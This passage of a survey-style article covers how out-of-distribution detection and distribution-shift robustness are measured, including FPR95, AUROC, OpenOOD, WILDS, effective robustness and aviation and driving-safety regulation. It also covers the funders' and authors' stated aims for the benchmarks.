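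The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95 or FPR@95) measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts. Lower is better. Other researchers treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of those and report the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes both conventions. The same detector can get quite different numbers under each, so a reader needs to know which one a paper uses. Here FPR95 always has the first meaning.

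AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Liu and colleagues found that energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On pictures of textures, energy had the better FPR95 but the worse AUROC. An engineer who has already fixed a threshold should care much more about performance at that threshold than about the average over all possible thresholds.

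### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The detector flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but it flags 5,075 inputs in total, so under 2% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. To raise that share to half while still flagging 80 unfamiliar inputs, it could wrongly flag only about 80 familiar ones, or 0.08% of all familiar inputs instead of 5%.

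An FPR95 of 20% is fairly good by current standards. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a strong ImageNet classifier with 21 detectors on many collections of unfamiliar images. The best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, both of which are carefully cleaned collections.

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so this problem doesn't show up in either score. Benchmarks also tend to contain a much higher share of unfamiliar inputs than most systems would meet. One standard test pairs 45,000 familiar images with 49,000 unfamiliar ones. On that test, the detector in the example would raise 39,200 true alarms and 2,250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be real.

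Because AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set, which was two thirds in their comparison of CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes. A developer would have to recalculate precision for the proportion expected in use, which is often unknown.

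*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of abnormal events in surveillance video at the threshold that catches 90% of abnormal frames. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. Most tests used video from a different dataset than the training video, but the median was still 26,406 when both came from the same dataset.

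Whether a high share of false alarms is acceptable depends on how disruptive each alarm is. In the worked example, people would review about 5% of inputs to catch 80% of the unfamiliar ones. A hospital might accept that to avoid a dangerous misdiagnosis, but a self-driving car that braked for every alarm would be useless.

### How OpenOOD assembles a test

Researchers usually build a test by treating one labelled dataset as familiar and other datasets, with different classes, as unfamiliar. Early papers paired different datasets, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD is a shared set of tests meant to fix this. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its current version, which includes about 40 methods and four standard tests.

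In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier is trained on 50,000 images, and the detector is then tested on 9,000 familiar images mixed with unfamiliar ones. The "near" unfamiliar sets show single objects, as CIFAR-10 does, but from other classes, such as bottles and apples. The "far" sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 2,500 unfamiliar images whose content overlapped with the familiar classes. They also reserved separate unfamiliar images for tuning, because earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test data.

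The ImageNet test has 45,000 familiar images. Its near sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-checked images. Its far sets are plant images from iNaturalist, texture images, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

The table gives AUROC in percent for five detectors that work on an already trained classifier. ASH alters the network's activations before computing an energy-style score.

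| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Energy clearly beats the 2016 baseline on the far ImageNet sets but not on the near ones. Results also depend on the details of a method. Mahalanobis distance barely beats guessing on the near ImageNet sets here. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tried eight classifiers on a much harder test, versions of Mahalanobis distance that first rescale the features had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight.

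Zhang and colleagues conclude that near cases are harder than far ones. On ImageNet, this is partly because they sorted the datasets into near and far by how well detectors did on them. They sorted the CIFAR datasets by content, and the pattern there is less regular. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the softmax baseline scored higher on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds altered images of familiar classes, including 10,000 from ImageNet-C, to the familiar inputs. The detector should accept these images because their labels haven't changed. On the near ImageNet sets, most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 10 points, and the softmax baseline's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Many detectors react to fog and blur as well as to new kinds of object. A system that abstained whenever such a detector flagged an image would refuse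 many images that its classifier could label correctly.

Zhang and colleagues planned a second version covering tasks such as locating objects and processing text, but in mid-2026 the OpenOOD project's documentation still listed version 1.5 as current. Other groups have extended the approach. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes an offshoot for models that link images with text, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) covers medical images, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) applies detectors to the recorded behaviour of a reinforcement-learning agent.

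*Fi-ImageNet-1k* is a much harder test for image classifiers. Its 655 images come from ImageNet itself, where annotators had originally mislabelled them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. At least two annotators agreed that each image shows something outside the 1,000 classes. Older tests take their unfamiliar images from other collections, so a detector may pick up differences in photographic style. The unfamiliar images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* were collected in the same way as the familiar ones. Among pairings of eight classifiers with 21 detectors, the best had an FPR95 of 64.4%, meaning it accepted nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

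### Scores that measure the wrong difference

A detector can score well by learning to recognize a particular test set. Developers fit some detectors using examples of unfamiliar data, then usually test them on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this practice with testing on an unfamiliar dataset not used for fitting. They fitted a linear rule to the network's features and compared it with a formula that needs no tuning. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

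| | Same unfamiliar dataset | New unfamiliar dataset | Untuned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet, most of the apparent gain over the untuned formula disappeared. On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse on new datasets, even though its reported score rose by almost 14 points. The middle column is the relevant one because a system in use will meet unfamiliar inputs from sources that nobody fitted it on. OpenOOD's usual practice of choosing a single constant on its separate tuning set did not inflate the score.

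Mistakes in building the test can also make a detector look far worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, well below chance. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC was 91.1%. A search for signs of the same mistake in 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, which is hard for other reasons, so the mistake is probably rare in established benchmarks.

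### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection that applies even to a well-built test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognize unfamiliar ones. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

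In one of their experiments, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. No scoring function based on those features could do much better, because they contained so little information about the difference.

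A model's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an image is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a model is reasonably unsure which one to name. Detectors based on confidence could barely tell these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 60%. Models are also often very confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, these detectors had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

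To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even this "oracle" made errors on the hard ImageNet-OOD set, and its AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect for the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. Real detectors did considerably worse, partly because only some features help separate a given unfamiliar set from ImageNet. Keeping only the helpful ones raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

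The usual remedies have the same weakness, according to Li and colleagues:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar examples. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- **An extra label.** A model with an added "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples in training resembled those in the test. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", handled bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
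- **Combining several models.** Disagreement between models reflects uncertainty caused by limited data. With more familiar data the models come to agree, even though just as many unfamiliar inputs exist.

Another idea is to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. Flagging the largest values gives about 92%, because nearly everything far below 0 is familiar. The best rule depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and even a perfect model of the familiar data provides only the denominator.

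Later results mostly fit this picture. Balachandran calls the two papers complementary and found a similar gap on correctly built tests. A classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, while detectors without such examples did worse. Rozumnyi and colleagues found the gap in models that match images with text. Given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best of these models had an FPR95 of 6.0%. With the best word lists a developer could have built in advance, it was about 51%. The models could recognize most of the objects, but only when someone supplied the right alternatives. Broad training can provide the features that a cat-and-truck classifier lacks, but nobody can list in advance everything a system might meet.

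Current detectors can still be useful despite this objection. Unusual features and low confidence often accompany unfamiliar inputs, and an AUROC above 90% on inputs far from the training data can be valuable. But these signals are proxies, and a good score on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

For some uses, detecting where an input came from is also the wrong goal. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to handle images from a new hospital well, rather than flag them as different. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting the classifier's own mistakes as separate tasks. Low confidence is more directly relevant to mistakes, and on familiar CIFAR-10 images it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. But when an object is outside the known classes, every answer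 is a mistake, and the classifier may still be confident.

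## Do better scores mean more reliable systems in use?

A shift benchmark covers a handful of shifts, and a system in use will encounter others. A benchmark score is evidence of reliability only if models that improve on the tested shifts also tend to improve on untested ones. Around 2020, several groups checked this by running large collections of models on many tests. Models with higher accuracy on unshifted data were often more accurate under shift too, and methods designed for robustness helped much less than their published scores had suggested.

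### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose model A labels 80% of a standard test set correctly and 75% of a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. A looks more robust because it lost 5 points and B lost 14, but B is still right slightly more often after the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a different correction from ImageNet-C's relative score. The correction compares each model with ordinary models that have the same accuracy on the standard test set.

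They took 78 ImageNet models that had no special robustness training and plotted each as a point, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. A line fitted through the points gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model f beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

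where acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift.

The axes of such a plot are usually stretched, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a trend in plain percentages would have to bend. One common choice, the probit scale, replaces each accuracy with the point z on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For an invented shift that lowers every ordinary model's z by 0.4, the line gives these values:

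| Standard accuracy | z | z after the shift | Expected accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.24 | 89% |

The drop shrinks from 16 points to 6 as ordinary accuracy rises, although none of these models has any special robustness. Model A is expected to score 67% after the shift but scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +8 points. Model B is expected to score 81% but scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5 points. A researcher looking for new ideas would want to know what A's developers did, but a hospital choosing between the two should probably still install B, because it scores one point higher after the shift.

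A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate under shift. If developers had produced A by modifying an ordinary model that scored 90% and 81%, their method would have reduced accuracy under shift by 6 points. Taori and colleagues call this difference from the unmodified model relative robustness. Adversarial training, which teaches a model on images altered to fool it, gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the unmodified network.

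### The accuracy line and its exceptions

*Accuracy on the Line* tested the pattern on more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. On probit axes, R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) was 0.997 for small photographs re-collected from a similar source, 0.990 for simulated fog and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Enlarging a model, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

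For shifts like these, the model with the better ordinary score will very likely do better after the shift too. But we can't tell in advance from the line how far accuracy will fall, because its slope and height differ from one shift to the next. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, points out that finding the slope and height requires labelled data from the new setting. It proposes estimating accuracy from how often models agree with each other, which doesn't require those labels.

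*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple mathematical model of why a line appears. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. With high probability, a linear classifier's accuracies before and after the shift then fall close to a line of slope α/γ on probit axes, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift (a probit value of 1.28) has about 82% after it (a probit value of about 0.90).

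The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the line can disappear. A natural shift could do the same by accident if it changed a feature that some models rely on and others don't.

The tumour detector is the most worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but did not remove it.

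Random pixel noise was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44 on small photographs. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as the bell-curve model predicts. The relation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough for the model that is more accurate before a shift to be the less accurate one after it.

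### Did robustness to image damage carry over?

ImageNet-C was useful partly because data from real shifts is expensive to collect, and developers hoped that robustness to simulated fog and blur would bring robustness to other changes. Taori and colleagues tested this with ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on the old and new sets, but models do clearly worse on the new one.

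Across models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over corruptions did. But models trained on those corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on the new datasets, so robustness to blur was at best a by-product of whatever makes models robust to natural shifts.

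Some gains did carry over. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, two methods that train on distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix) together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) adds that AugMix improves robustness to changes in texture, context and weather. A plausible explanation is that a method helps when its distortions remove the same cues as the natural shift. Paintings change an object's texture, as do many image distortions, but nobody has described as clearly what changes in ImageNetV2.

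Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, but in 2020 the benefit on ImageNetV2 was small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points there, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A larger dataset did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Removing images or whole classes from ImageNet's training set lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

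### Special training methods against a strong baseline

On WILDS, methods such as CORAL and IRM did poorly compared with ordinary training (ERM). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They did this for nine methods with many settings, repeated the whole experiment three times, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

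With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best method, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst, Group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for choosing settings, and no method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of them.

Earlier papers had reported clear gains over ERM, but the new ERM results were better than all of theirs. On one popular dataset, ERM reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published specialised method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, all of which also improve ordinary accuracy. They say other methods might benefit from the same changes. Even so, much of the earlier reported progress probably came from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM.

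Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM and ERM on a dataset of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When they chose settings using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, barely better than guessing between the two labels. When they used the hidden domain instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. So IRM could learn something useful, but a developer without data from the new domain would not have known which version to install. Each method assumes that something stays constant across domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable in advance.

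### Web-scale pretraining

These comparisons mostly used networks trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images or more. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with captions. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", using only the names of the labels and no training examples for the task. Developers can also fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data.

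Such models have made ImageNet-C much easier. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. The stronger models kept high accuracy even on severely damaged images, and their scores were too close together for the test to separate them well. But ImageNet-C isn't completely solved. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy visibly fell from the third of five severity levels under Gaussian noise, and from the fourth under shot noise, a grainy effect typical of low light.

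The high scores may be partly due to training on images with similar damage. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's effects and found close matches. This shows that the collection contains similar pictures, but not whether it contains copies of the test images.

To test how models handle unfamiliar image damage, Li and colleagues invented six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large pretrained model scored 99.8% on clean images but averaged about 57% across the six distortions, ranging from 88% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares to 25% with stickers. Fine-tuning on examples of the same distortions raised the average by about 30 points, to about 88%, so the distorted images still contained enough information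 to identify most objects.

Pretraining does more than prepare models for particular tests. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people under laboratory conditions. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three, although the models had probably never seen any of them in training. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on comparable tests. The models make different mistakes from people and may use cues such as the background, but they clearly cope better with strange images than they used to.

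How much of the improvement counts as effective robustness depends on which ordinary test sets are used as the baseline. CLIP looks very robust when its ordinary accuracy is measured only on ImageNet, which is not the source of its training data. Its advantage shrinks when the comparison uses several ordinary test sets that together cover what each model was trained on, because much of the apparent robustness is good performance on familiar kinds of data.

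Web data helps less where the web has few relevant pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports consistently low zero-shot scores for a mid-sized CLIP model on the WILDS wildlife and satellite image datasets. Fine-tuning raises both scores substantially, but a model fine-tuned on one set of cameras must still work on new ones. One popular method, which blends the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, did well on familiar cameras and regions but gained less on unfamiliar ones. Researchers are still working on this trade-off, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports better results on both datasets from a penalty on how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs.

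The content of the pretraining data seems to matter as well as its amount. In *Accuracy on the Line*, pretraining on ImageNet put wildlife models on a different line, but satellite models stayed on the same one. This may be because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera position, while satellite images are all taken from directly above.

A model that learned about fog from foggy photographs on the web will probably work better in fog, so an engineer has no reason to object to it. But its fog score is then little evidence of how it will perform in conditions that the web doesn't cover.

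### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance builds on "learning assurance", a documented process for showing that the data, the training and the finished component meet stated requirements. It also uses an operational design domain, which EASA distinguishes from the wider operational domain of the whole system. For a camera that helps a pilot land, the design domain might specify daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways and a range of approach angles.

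ImageNet-C's scores are hard to use in such a specification, because its five severities of fog don't correspond to any visibility in metres. A developer would need test images from each part of the design domain and a required level of performance for each part.

The aircraft also has to recognise when it has left that domain. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore a required part of the system. Engineers have flight-tested such a monitor, built from several smaller ones that each cover different conditions.

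Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aviation aims for. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, T failure-free hours show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Developers therefore need a safety argument that combines tests of the component with evidence about the monitor and about how the rest of the aircraft responds when the component fails.

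The rules for this are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA's existing guidance sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited help in turning assumptions about operation into evidence about a neural network.

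### A driving system in fog and glare

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can go wrong when a system meets poor conditions on the road. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and a human driver must supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, finished a preliminary evaluation of that software. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included additional crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected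 it. Tesla has developed an update that, according to the company's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The agency has not concluded that FSD is defective. It moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimated would cover 3.2 million vehicles, and was still requesting information in July. The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate without the distance driven, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The public documents also don't describe FSD's training data. The network may have seen plenty of fog and glare in training, in which case this would be a failure in difficult conditions but not strictly a distribution shift.

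In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for much more specific information than a benchmark provides. The agency wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It also asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. AUROC, the usual score for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, doesn't measure this delay. It treats images as separate cases, so the score is no higher when an alarm comes early enough for a driver to brake.

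### What an engineer can infer from a score

A shift score is most useful for comparing models. Where many models have fallen on a line, a higher score is good evidence that a model will do better than others under similar conditions. This can fail, as it did on the tumour data, in settings where a mistake could do serious harm, so the comparison needs checking for each use.

Bad scores are often more informative than good ones. If a model misses half the objects in simulated fog, its developers should investigate that weakness before anyone relies on the model in real fog. A good score shows only that the model handled one simulation of fog, perhaps after training on thousands of similar pictures.

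A good estimate of how often a system will fail in a particular place requires labelled data from that place. Suppose a hospital tests a tumour detector on 300 of its own cases, chosen at random from separate patients, and finds 15 errors. The detector's error rate at that hospital is probably between about 3% and 8%. The hospital learns more about its own risk from this small test than from a high rank on a public leaderboard, but only while its scanners, stains and patients stay much the same.

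## What did the benchmarks' authors and funders say the work was for?

The papers that introduced the shift benchmarks gave practical reasons for the work, such as safer image recognition and models that still work at a new hospital. Some of the people who funded or wrote them were more concerned about catastrophe than the papers suggest. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that helped fund WILDS, supported research of this kind under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote ImageNet-C, later explained that he and three co-authors had kept such risks implicit in a research agenda to avoid putting readers off.

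### The reasons in the papers

Hendrycks and Dietterich begin by noting that snow, blur and pixelation don't confuse people, even in new combinations. They write that giving computers the same robustness is a goal in its own right and also essential for deep learning systems in "safety-critical applications". In their abstract, they present ImageNet-C as a way to show which classifiers are preferable for such applications, without specifying the applications or how reliable a classifier would have to be.

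They also wanted to improve research practice. Earlier studies had each used their own distortions, and a shared dataset would make it harder for researchers to change the criteria or select favorable results. They also hoped for networks that don't depend on spurious correlations or on cues that aren't essential to the object, such as the grass behind a cow. This last aim concerns what a network has learned as well as how often it is right, but the benchmark measures it only through the network's answers.

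In the same introduction, Hendrycks and Dietterich treat detecting unfamiliar inputs as another branch of robustness research. They list work on "unknown unknowns", including the softmax baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel, alongside work on adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

Koh and colleagues pointed out that developers can rarely collect training data from every hospital or wildlife camera where a model will be used, and that standard models often do poorly on under-represented demographic groups. They hoped that a common set of realistic datasets would focus researchers' attention and lead to models that people could deploy "reliably in the wild". They would count an algorithm as a substantial advance even if it helped with only one type of shift.

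These two introductions describe serious harms, such as a missed tumour, that are limited to a particular use. Neither mentions loss of control over AI.

### The money behind WILDS

Koh and colleagues say that an Open Philanthropy award and a US National Science Foundation grant funded the project. They separately thank many other supporters of the research groups involved, including US military research agencies, Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and UnitedHealth.

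WILDS doesn't specify which Open Philanthropy award supported it. The most likely candidate is a $1,337,600 grant for research on AI safety and alignment by Percy Liang and three graduate students, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). Liang is the last-listed author of WILDS, the usual place for the head of a research group, and the group built and published the benchmark during the grant period, July 2017 to July 2021. Open Philanthropy made the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI", which it counts among global catastrophic risks. It wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and help establish AI safety as a field.

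The grant description predates WILDS and doesn't mention distribution shift. Liang planned to choose from four topics:

- resistance to adversarial attacks
- checking that machine learning systems are correctly implemented
- models that know what they don't know
- the use of ordinary language to specify rewards and goals

The third is close to detecting unfamiliar inputs. The fourth is much closer to the question of what an agent is trying to do. Open Philanthropy deliberately left the agenda open, so work on distribution shift would have fitted.

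Liang gave two reasons for the research. First, he thought his group could make progress that experiments would verify, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, although this would be much harder to evaluate. Second, he expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, which might attract more and better researchers to work on them.

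Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, which it attributed largely to differing intuitions. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Two technical advisors recommended the grant even though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy was nevertheless "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests and values.

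Even if the WILDS acknowledgement refers to a different award, the funder's purpose was probably the same. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1.5 million over three years, under the same focus area, for AI safety and alignment research led by Liang. It stated its purpose most explicitly in a $320,000 grant to Robin Jia at the University of Southern California, whom Koh and colleagues thank for advice on WILDS. That grant was for work on adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization "as a means to improve AI safety".

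A grant is good evidence of what the funder wanted but much weaker evidence of what WILDS's 23 authors wanted. Some of them worked at a drug company or an agricultural research institute and may simply have needed models that classify cells or find wheat heads correctly.

### An earlier worry about values

Another grant to Liang, from the Future of Life Institute, is more relevant to the problem of a wrong goal. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes a recommended grant of $255,160 and three obstacles to safe AI.

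The first obstacle is that training only fits a system's outputs to the examples. The result might be a self-driving system that does well on validation tests but "does not understand the human values underlying the desired outputs". The second is that developers design for one set of test conditions, so a car that drives well on most days may drive arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. The third is that most systems can't detect when their assumptions have failed, so they keep acting on inputs far outside their scope. The shift benchmarks address the second obstacle, and the detection benchmarks address the third.

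In the technical plan, the researchers would handle changed conditions with minimax optimization, which means choosing the model with the best worst-case result across a family of possible conditions. Group DRO applies the same idea to groups in the training data. To handle failed assumptions, they would test the system while it runs and switch to a reasonable fallback when a test fails.

The first obstacle is somewhat different in the technical plan than in the summary. In the plan, the problem is that algorithms often fail to learn the underlying reason for making certain predictions, and the proposed remedy is a statistical method for inferring hidden variables behind the data. Researchers can work on this problem, but it is narrower than the one in the summary, because a car could correctly infer every hidden fact about the road and still drive in a way its passengers would not want.

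### The 2021 roadmap

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) was the fullest attempt to place robustness and detection within AI safety. It set out problems that machine learning researchers could start on in the next few years. It revised and expanded the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also co-written.

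Hendrycks and colleagues sort the problems into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means giving systems good objectives and having them pursue those objectives safely. The fourth area, which they first called "External Safety" and later renamed "Systemic Safety", covers the context in which people use AI, such as computer security and the quality of political decisions.

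Their arguments for starting early come mostly from the history of engineering and don't depend on any view about superintelligent machines. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. The internet was designed without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully fixed it. Competition can also lead companies to cut corners, as when Boeing rushed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

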